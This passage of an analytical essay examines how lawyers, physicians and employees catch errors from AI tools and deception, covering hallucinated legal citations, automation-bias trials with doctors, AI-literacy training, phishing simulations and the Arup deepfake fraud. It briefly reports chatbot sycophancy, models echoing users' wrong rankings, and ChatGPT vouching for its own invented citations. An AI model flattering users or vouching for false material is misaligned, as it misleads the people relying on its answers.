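Hopkins's distinction fits the Sullivan & Cromwell failure well. The false citations were in plain sight and there is no sign that versions were mixed up, so the remaining explanation is a failure of verification. Hopkins cites UK government guidance that reviewers need expertise, time and authority, but a partner could have all three and still approve a brief without opening any of the cases it cites. He recommends testing whether reviewers catch realistic errors under their normal working conditions, and tying each approval to a specific version so that any later change is visible.

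He doesn't test these proposals, and he chose his cases to illustrate the argument, so they don't show which breakdown is most common. The version problem looks the easiest to fix. Software can compare the approved file with the one about to go out and block it if they differ, which would turn an administrative measure into an engineered safeguard.

### Counting the cases

The best-known count of these failures is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin maintains. It held 1,455 cases from courts around the world on 17 May 2026. Charlotin includes cases in which a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out allegations that no court took up. On a strict reading of that rule, the Sullivan & Cromwell motion might not qualify, since Glenn's opinion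 does not mention the errors.

The total can't yield an error rate, because it is the product of four numbers that nobody knows:

cases counted = *N* × *e* × *f* × *w*

Here *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* the share of them that contain hallucinated material, *f* the share of those that someone discovers, and *w* the share of discovered errors that a court discusses in writing. If people filed 100,000 such documents and courts wrote about one in ten of the faulty ones, 1,000 recorded cases would mean 10,000 faulty documents, an error rate of 10%. If people filed a million and courts wrote about every faulty one, the same 1,000 cases would mean an error rate of 0.1%.

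Growth in the total is just as ambiguous. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, downloaded the US entries in October 2025 and found 114 cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people who represented themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 US cases by the start of June 2026, nearly four times as many. Lawyers may have become more careless, but more people may also have used AI, and opponents and judges certainly had more reason to check citations. Counts also differ by source. In the same week of June, the legal database Lexis had attached its hallucination warning to 889 cases and its rival Westlaw to 797.

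Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the 129 firms and offices in the lawyers' cases were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. This doesn't establish that large firms check better, because small firms may file more of the relevant documents, or large firms may resolve such matters by promptly sending a letter of apology before a judge writes about them.

### Which measures would have caught it

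Different kinds of hallucinations reach courts, and a measure that catches one kind may miss another. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis plans to label four kinds for its users. The right-hand columns of the table follow from what each kind involves.

| Hallucination | What a search for the citation finds | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Nothing | The search |
| Invented case name attached to a real citation | A different case | Comparing the names |
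| Invented quotation from a real case | The right case | Searching the case for the words |
| Invented ruling from a real case | The right case | Reading the case and understanding it |

Most of the serious errors at Sullivan & Cromwell seem to belong in the lower half of the table. The firm mainly corrected quotations, page numbers and descriptions of cases that exist. A lawyer who only looked up each citation in a database and checked that the case name matched would have missed many of these errors.

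**Training** can tell lawyers all this, and it may have prevented errors in other briefs that the firm filed. One failure can't show how much training helps, but it does show that a thorough course, a tracking system and a written duty are not enough when nothing else enforces the check. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of new cases entered the database after the American Bar Association issued formal guidance on AI in July 2024, and that some lawyers evidently never see the news stories about other cases. But the number of lawyers using AI was presumably rising too, so the guidance may still have helped. Two trials with physicians have tested the effect of training more directly.

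**Checking every source** is the measure that fits all four rows. *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026), published by Above the Law, a news site for lawyers, describes the traditional method. A junior lawyer prints out the cases and goes through the brief line by line with a ruler and a red pen, then a more senior colleague does the same. Both start from the printed cases, so the two checks are largely independent. The article also raises the concern that people check a draft less strictly when AI has produced more of it. It gives no evidence for this beyond the incidents themselves, but automation bias makes it plausible.

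The drawback is the time that checking takes. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but creates fifteen minutes of checking for an experienced colleague. That may still be worthwhile, he says, but the organisation should know who is doing the extra work. If the same few people have to check twice as many drafts, the control gets weaker while its entry on the risk register stays the same. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a case in which a Delaware lawyer filed a brief that colleagues elsewhere had sent him at the last minute, and it cited false authorities. The judge found that he too had broken the rules of professional conduct, but fined only the other two lawyers.

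**Automatic citation checkers** don't get tired and can check every citation in every filing. Above the Law mentions BriefCatch's RealityCheck, and Charlotin has built one called PelAIkan. They should be good at catching the errors in the top two rows of the table and, if they have the full text of the cases, invented quotations. Checking whether a ruling supports an argument is harder, and a checker that uses AI may get it wrong, which is why Neals's clerks have to verify their checking tool's work. These accounts give no published detection rate for either product, so a firm that buys one should first test it on briefs with planted errors. How the firm installs it also matters, because a busy lawyer can ignore a report, like a hospital bed alarm, but can't ignore a filing system that rejects any brief with an unresolved citation.

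Lawyers have also tried to avoid invented citations by using specialist research tools. These rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a library of real documents and a language model then writes an answer from what it finds. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, so using one was no guarantee of accuracy at the time. The study also covered GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and its figures are not a guide to the tools lawyers can buy today. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved those of Lexis. These counts can't show which product was safer without figures for how many lawyers used each one.

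**Court rules** make whoever files a document responsible for checking it. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The wording covers invented cases and, on a sensible reading, invented quotations. But the verification is still a promise by the person who was supposed to check. Sullivan & Cromwell had a similar duty, and Dietderich acknowledged in his letter that the New York court's rules made him responsible for accuracy. Pfefferkorn would like every court to require lawyers to declare that they understand AI tools can make mistakes, but expects some to sign and then file a false citation anyway. A rule would do more if it required evidence of the check, such as a link to each authority and the passage relied on, because a court clerk can easily spot a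 missing link.

**Sanctions** come after the harm and vary widely from judge to judge. The lawyers in *Mata* and their firm had to pay $5,000. A Connecticut judge fined a lawyer $3,500 even though he had promised to change how he verified his work, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors In Taco TM*. In New York, a judge who had already imposed case-terminating sanctions on a lawyer ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to compensate the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

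Penalties may not deter lawyers well. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawyer in a case called *Flycatcher* who presented more false citations in his reply to the court's order about sanctions for the earlier ones. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case each, one of whom had four in 30 days. These lawyers were not deterred, but the database can't show how many others were. In May 2026, a judge in Maine instead ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Given what happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, the procedures seem more valuable than the course.

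Penalties also depend on somebody finding the error, and in many cases the opposing side found it. Opponents have a strong motive to look up every authority and no reason to trust the draft. The same lawyers can be much less alert to errors on their own side. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* noted that Boies Schiller had itself apologised to a court in Washington state earlier in 2026, because its lawyers failed to catch hallucinations that a co-counsel's AI tool had put into a joint filing. A press office has no opposing counsel to catch a false statistic in a briefing, so it would need to assign someone to check its work as an opponent would.

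## Two trials with physicians trained to question AI advice

Nobody can calculate the rate at which Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers detect AI errors, because nobody knows how many they caught in other drafts. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. A team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan did this in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically, according to the team's paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

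### Planted errors in three of six cases

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical references. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

A computer assigned half the physicians to a control group, which got error-free advice on all six cases. The other half saw the same cases, but the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these errors are subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

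The scoring covered reasoning as well as the final answer. Under the plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case and earned a point for each plausible one. They also earned one or two points for findings that supported or opposed a diagnosis, one or two for their top diagnosis, and one or two for each of up to three next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from, and the total was converted to a percentage.

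| Score | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The differences come from a statistical model, so they don't exactly equal one average minus the other. The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The loss in reasoning scores could be anywhere from 8 to 20 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

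These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case. The loss was probably larger among those who read the advice, since physicians who never opened it could not be misled by it.

### What the trial can't separate

All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced automation bias. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The trial does show that the training did not make physicians immune to bad advice. If they had all spotted the planted errors and worked out the right answers, the two groups should have scored about the same. The researchers conclude that automation bias persists even in trained physicians.

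That is the most likely explanation, but the 14 points may overstate the bias, because the control group had correct advice on every case. A physician in the other group who recognised and discarded a wrong recommendation still had to solve that case without help, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone.

The missing help could have lowered scores a lot. In another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed a similar set of vignettes. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing 27.5 points on three of six cases would lower the overall score by almost 14 points, the loss the Lahore team found. So the Lahore physicians could, in principle, have rejected every wrong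 recommendation and still scored that much lower.

The comparison between trials is rough. The control group scored higher in the Lahore trial, which suggests that its cases may have been easier. If so, physicians working alone would have lost fewer points. A third group with no AI advice would have shown whether this was true.

The 27.5-point gain is also a reason not to treat the Lahore result as evidence against using AI for diagnosis. The researchers made half the recommendations wrong for one group, presumably a much higher rate than doctors see in practice. In the other trial, the language model alone outscored the physicians who had access to it by 11.5 points, so those physicians were also failing to use good advice. A course that only made physicians more suspicious of AI could lead them to ignore more of its good advice.

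### Trained users against untrained users

To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to include an untrained group and count both how often participants accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Puppart and Aru (2025) did both in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, though with only 36 Estonian students in their last year of school.

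Nineteen randomly assigned students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's suggested solution, which was wrong for half the puzzles.

| | Short introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
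| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall of about 7 points in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the rise of almost 18 points in the second was statistically significant. Even if both effects are real, the text would reduce the total number of bad decisions only if ChatGPT were wrong on more than about 71% of the puzzles, and a tool wrong that often would not be worth using.

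The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect on over-reliance. However, Puppart and Aru excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the AI-literacy text. This should have made the text look more effective than it would be in a workplace, where an employer can't exclude staff who click through a course.

The evidence in favour of training comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). In a two-hour workshop, pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

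The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The design is weaker than a randomised trial because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been more diligent. Clerc and colleagues also did not measure whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, the skill that matters most for catching hallucinations.

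They also found that pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, had almost no correlation with their performance (*r* = 0.01). This is relevant to how organisations evaluate training. The reported rise in Assist users' confidence may be just as poor a guide to their performance.

Practice may explain why the workshop did better than the text. Pupils who have rewritten a bad prompt can do it again two days later, whereas reading about hallucinations still leaves a student to work out how to find one. But the two studies also differed in the participants' age, the task and the behaviour they measured, so this is only a guess.

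Training can also be only a partial fix. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied chatbots' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Instruction in AI literacy and prompting improved the chatbot's advice by making it less likely to copy a user's incorrect rankings directly, but users' errors still appeared in its answers.

None of these three studies tested professionals. They make it plausible that hands-on training changes how people use a chatbot, but they give little reason to expect that a short course will help a physician catch a subtle error in a fluently written recommendation.

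### A rating next to the recommendation

In its next trial, the Lahore team kept the training and added a measure at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, but this time both groups saw them.

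One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a two-part cue whenever they opened a recommendation. The top part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a general reminder that it can be wrong. The bottom part showed a rating of that particular recommendation, as a percentage and a coloured light.

The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different developers: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the three was therefore the model that had supplied the advice. In its registration of the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences set these rules for the colours:

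- Red means that the average confidence is below ChatGPT's general accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that level but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even then.

Suppose ChatGPT's general accuracy is 80%. Confidence ratings of 95%, 95% and 40% from three models average about 77%, so the light is red. If the lowest rating is 55% instead, the average is about 82% and the light is orange. A single low rating therefore turns the light red only if it is very low.

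Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is probably real, but it could be too small to matter much or almost twice the estimate. This result does not show that the cue recovers half of the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, because the two trials used different AI models and compared different things.

The newer trial helps answer the question the older one left open. Both groups received the same flawed advice, so the loss of correct advice can't explain the difference between them. The physicians without the cue had taken AI training and evidently could have done better with the recommendations they had, which makes it more likely that some of them trusted those recommendations too much.

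The gain might not come entirely from catching errors, though. Physicians who saw an orange or green light could also have become more willing to use correct advice they would otherwise have ignored. That would be a benefit, but a different one from reducing automation bias.

### Why a cue might work where a course doesn't

A course can teach a physician that some recommendations are wrong, but not which ones. She has 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, so she can't investigate every claim in depth. A red light suggests where to spend the time. It also gives her new information about the case, whereas a reminder of the course would only repeat what she already knows.

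People may not be able to supply that information themselves. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so these ratings didn't show whether the AI's influence had helped. The study had no untrained group, so the lecture may still have had some effect.

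A more specific course could teach the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why earlier attempts at this had not fully succeeded. They confirmed that such failure patterns exist, but automatic methods for discovering them gave mixed results. A course can teach only the patterns that have been found, and its list may go out of date when the model changes.

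The timing of the cue can't be the whole explanation, because general warnings often fail even when they appear next to the advice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) showed 186 medical students advice that was attributed to ChatGPT and disagreed with their diagnosis. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. However, they were already reluctant to follow the AI, so there was little over-reliance for the warning to reduce.

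Telling people to be sceptical also did not help in a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. They asked participants to classify images with AI advice that got worse over time, and told some to question every piece of it. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account from their research centre, TRR 318, reports that the instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to make their performance worse. Participants did trust the AI less as its errors increased, so they responded more to the errors than to the instruction.

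Some general warnings do work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified tissue images for a fictitious disease with suggestions from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions than those told it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, so the Lahore team might get a larger effect by displaying ChatGPT's error rate instead of its accuracy.

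Even a useful warning may not prevent every error that AI help causes. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who got AI help and a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. But the task was easy without help, unlike most diagnoses, so the result doesn't show that physicians would do better without AI.

Qazi and colleagues did not test the two parts of their cue separately. The other experiments suggest that the rating for each case produced most of the cue's effect, but the general accuracy figure may also have contributed.

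Software could also delay the advice by requiring physicians to enter a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. A delay would not need a second model to rate the advice, but it would take time and would not suit doctors editing AI-drafted replies to patients, because those doctors start from the AI's text.

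### When the rating is wrong

A red light on correct advice wastes a physician's time and may lead her to reject the advice. If this happens often, she will probably start ignoring red lights. A reassuring light on wrong advice could be more dangerous because it may stop her from checking advice she would otherwise have checked.

Some invented numbers show how good the rating has to be. Suppose a physician catches 50% of wrong recommendations when there is no rating. With one, she catches 80% of the wrong recommendations marked red, but only 30% of the others, because the absence of a red light reassures her. If the rating marks a share *s* of wrong recommendations red, her overall detection rate is

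0.8 × *s* + 0.3 × (1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.5 × *s*.

If the rating marks 80% of the errors red, she catches 70% of all errors, which is much better than before. If it marks only 20% red, she catches 40%, and the hospital would do better to switch the rating off. The rating breaks even when it marks 40% of the errors red. The real figures could be very different, but any rating that makes people relax has a break-even point.

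The 2026 trial was probably a favourable test of the rating. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was assessing mistakes it had not made. In a hospital, it would be assessing its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also make it confident in that diagnosis.

The other two models are meant to reduce this danger, but they may make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared AI judges of factual claims, including one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family. These two were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Independent guesses would have matched only about a third of the time. The study tested fact-checking rather than diagnosis, but it shows that models from different families can make the same errors.

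Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tended to coincide more when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. More accurate models make fewer errors, so a rating built from them could still be an improvement, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, two models that agree may both be right or may have made the same error, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. A hospital should therefore test such a rating on errors the advising model has made on its own, as well as on planted ones.

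Users can sometimes learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence ratings. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI's answer was correct from its stated confidence alone. They improved with practice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Physicians would find this harder, because they may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes they never find out.

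## Training staff to recognise deceptive messages and deepfakes

Phishing emails and deepfakes come from people who want the recipient to make a mistake and who can try something else if the first attempt fails. That probably makes them harder to train staff against than an AI's unintended errors, such as wrong advice ChatGPT gives a physician. But phishing is a much older problem, so researchers have been able to test anti-phishing training on thousands of employees in their ordinary jobs.

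### Ten fake emails at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California, sent its staff simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees. Each person got one email a month, from a set of ten, and failed by clicking on the link.

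The organisation had randomly divided staff into five groups, and the link led each group to a different web page. The control group saw an ordinary error message. The other four saw a lesson, either generic or about the email they had just clicked on, and either static or interactive. Security companies call this embedded training, because staff see the lesson as soon as they make the mistake.

| Group | What staff saw after clicking | Average click rate | Lessons finished |
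|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An error message | 13.8% | n/a |
| Generic static | General tips | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| Generic interactive | Questions about an example email | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Contextual static | Tips about the email they clicked on | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Contextual interactive | Questions about the email they clicked on | 12.1% | 23.5% |

In a simple average over the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is statistically significant but far smaller than the differences between emails: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall sharply, and without a control group it might well attribute the drop to training.

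An attacker often needs only one click. If 20 people receive the same email and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 95% at the control group's average rate and 92% at the trained groups' rate. AI may raise both figures by helping attackers write better emails, but Ho and colleagues used a security company's templates and did not test AI-written messages.

The effect was small partly because the lessons reached few people at a time. Only staff who clicked got one, and fewer than 10% clicked in the first month, although 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth month. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme, not of taking a lesson. Most staff who got a lesson ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24% were finished.

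UC San Diego Health also requires a yearly security course, which staff can't dismiss by closing a page. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. People who had completed it in the past month did about as well as those who were overdue. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of lessons, because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group. A course with a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern, though earlier studies suggest the benefit of security training fades within months.

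### Why people who finish a lesson may be different

The most encouraging result is that staff who had finished at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than staff who were offered one and did not finish. Staff who finish lessons may already be more careful, so this result doesn't establish that requiring everyone to finish would reduce clicks.

Staff decided for themselves whether to finish the lesson. Someone who patiently answers every question after an embarrassing mistake may also read emails carefully, and might have clicked less often in later months without any lesson. The random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it determined which lesson people were offered, not who completed it.

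Ho and colleagues reasonably reply that if careful people simply finish more lessons, those who finished the static ones should also have done better later. Instead, each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. But finishing an interactive lesson takes more effort, since the button that records completion appears only after the last question. In the generic versions, staff finished half as many interactive lessons as static ones, so the interactive finishers may have been a more unusual group. This explanation is less convincing for the contextual versions, where completion rates were almost equal, and Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

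Comparing the full groups avoids the problem, because staff were assigned to them at random. The advantage of interactive lessons then almost disappears, with an average click rate of 12.0% against 12.1% for static lessons. Interactive lessons could still have helped the few who finished them, since a 19% improvement among so few people would barely change the average. An employer could test this by requiring a random half of the staff who click to complete the lesson, then comparing everyone in that half with everyone in the other.

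Other large trials are no more favourable. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training did not make them more resilient, and may have made some more susceptible. A later study from the same research group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement, but according to Ho and colleagues, staff in that study did just as well if they only got an email warning of consequences for future failures. The training may have helped simply by reminding staff that phishing exists.

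### The case for training people to report

Trained staff can also report deceptive emails to the security team, which these click rates don't measure. An attacker needs only one person to click, but the team may be able to block the email for everybody after a single report.

DomainTools, a security company, quotes Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which users with more recent training reported about 21% of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. If an email goes to 20 people, again assuming that they act independently, the higher rate raises the chance that at least one of them reports it from 64% to 99%. Training therefore looks very useful for reporting, although the same kind of calculation makes it look almost useless against clicks.

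The speed of reporting also matters, because a report can't protect someone who has already clicked. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the extra work was acceptable for the organisation and that staff kept reporting over long periods. These findings strongly support giving staff an easy way to report, but they don't show that training made staff faster. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. Verizon's comparison could also have the same weakness as the comparison between people who did and did not finish a lesson, if conscientious employees are quicker both to take a course and to report.

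Ho and colleagues expect technical measures to be a better investment than training against phishing links. A password manager can fill in a password only on the correct website, so it leaves the box empty on a fake login page even if the employee thinks the page is real. The employee could still type the password, but if the account also requires a hardware security key, the attacker would need more than the password. These measures work well against stolen logins, but they do nothing when an attacker persuades an employee to log in to the real bank and send money.

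### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction" from somebody claiming to be the company's UK-based chief financial officer, according to Ed Holmes of the law firm Stewarts. The employee was suspicious at first, but Fortune (2024) reported that he put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues.

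Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, which Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made using video and audio of the real people from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He discovered the fraud about a week later when he contacted headquarters, Business Insider reported. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, though it declined to confirm the size of the loss, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*.

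Awareness training aims to make people suspicious of messages like this one, and the employee was already suspicious. His mistake was to trust what looked like confirmation from several familiar faces, on a channel the attackers had set up. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made a similar mistake when they relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own citations.

### Can people learn to spot a deepfake?

The employee might have ended the call if he had been better at recognising synthetic faces. Two recent experiments used still images to test whether people can learn this skill.

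*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,200 Americans randomly received one of five short lessons or no lesson. Without a lesson, people recognised 61.3% of the fake images. Written tips about typical errors, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows, raised this to 68.8%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. The other three lessons, which were a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work, had no significant effect.

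Two weeks later, none of the trained groups did significantly better than the untrained one. The group that had seen the pictures was still about five points ahead, so some benefit may have lasted, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The lessons may have made people more suspicious of real photographs. People who had seen the example pictures recognised 80.0% of the real photographs, compared with 84.0% in the untrained group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine, and a test for no meaningful change was inconclusive, so the data do not establish Geissler and colleagues' claim that the lessons had no such effect. In most offices nearly all images are genuine, so a lesson that catches 13 more fakes in 100 but rejects four more genuine images in 100 is a poor trade-off there.

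Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) reported a longer-lasting effect in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They trained 524 people to recognise fake faces from one of five image generators. Some got a general lesson on all five, and others got one on the errors typical of the generator whose images they would see.

The specific lesson worked much better than the general one for some generators. With images from GPT-5, accuracy on single pictures rose from 82.0% to 93.9% after the specific lesson, but only from 75.1% to 75.7% after the general one. The general lesson also made people worse at recognising real photographs in the tests for three of the five generators, while the specific lessons caused no significant loss.

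Five months later, 342 participants took the test again, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Most of the follow-up images had also appeared in the test after training, so some people may have remembered them. Results on new images were similar, but Guo and colleagues treat these only as descriptive evidence. Their study also had no untrained group, so practice at the test may explain part of the improvement. Geissler and colleagues used both an untrained group and new images, so their two-week result is more reliable evidence of how long the effect of a short lesson lasts.

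Lessons about a specific generator go out of date as generators improve, and GPT-5's images are already more than a year old. A company could repeat the training every few months, but the more basic problem is that an employee on a video call doesn't know which generator the attacker is using, so the company would have to guess which one to cover.

Voices may be even harder to judge. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) suggests that people are becoming more distrustful even without training. Its 1,768 participants recognised 71.2% of fake recordings, close to the 72.9% in a 2021 study, but 64.1% of genuine ones, down from 72.7%. The two studies used different recordings, so the comparison is rough. At the 2026 rate, people would wrongly reject about 360 of every 1,000 genuine voice messages. People don't expect fakes at work, so they would reject fewer genuine messages there but probably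 also miss more fakes.

Most such experiments also leave out the pressure that a fraudster applies. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that they usually play short clips of neutral speech, without urgency or appeals to authority. An accounts clerk whose finance chief seems to be waiting for an answer is less free to stop and check the video for signs of a fake.

### Stopping the payment when the employee believes the call

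A company can instead assume that the fake will be convincing and design its payment process so that one person believing it is not enough to release a payment. The two main rules are the call-back and dual approval. For the call-back, PhishingBox, a company that sells security training, advises staff to confirm payment changes "using a known phone number, not the number in the request". Dual approval means that two people must approve a payment, as some software teams require for changes to live systems.

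Suppose a clerk has just been on a call like Arup's, is fully convinced and enters a payment of HK$13 million, about the average of the 15 transfers. With both rules in place, the following happens:

1. The payment system holds the transfer, because the company has never paid this account before.
2. The system sends it to a second approver, a treasury manager who was not on the video call.
3. She looks up the finance chief's number in the company directory, ignores any number in the message or the meeting invitation, and calls him.
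4. The real finance chief tells her that he never asked for the payment, and she rejects it. If he doesn't answer, the money stays where it is.
5. She alerts the security team and the bank, who look for other payments to the same account.

Nobody has to notice that the video was fake, because a deepfake doesn't redirect a call to the real finance chief's number. To do that, the attackers would also have to take over his phone line or alter the directory, which is possible but much harder than editing a YouTube clip.

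The rules work better together than separately. If the company relies only on the clerk to call back, he may not bother, since he thinks he has just spoken to his boss. If it relies only on a second approver, she may ask the clerk whether the payment is genuine, and he will honestly say that he saw the finance chief ask for it. Her approval would then rest on the clerk's mistake, so in this example the manager makes the call.

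Dual approval is an engineered safeguard because software can enforce it by refusing to release money on one person's login. A payment system cannot easily check whether the manager dialled the right number, so the call-back remains an administrative measure that someone should audit from time to time.

If payment rules apply only above a certain amount, a fraudster can split the sum into smaller payments. A hold on every new account closes that gap, and at Arup it should have stopped the first payment to each of the five accounts. If Arup did have rules like these, they did not stop the fraud.

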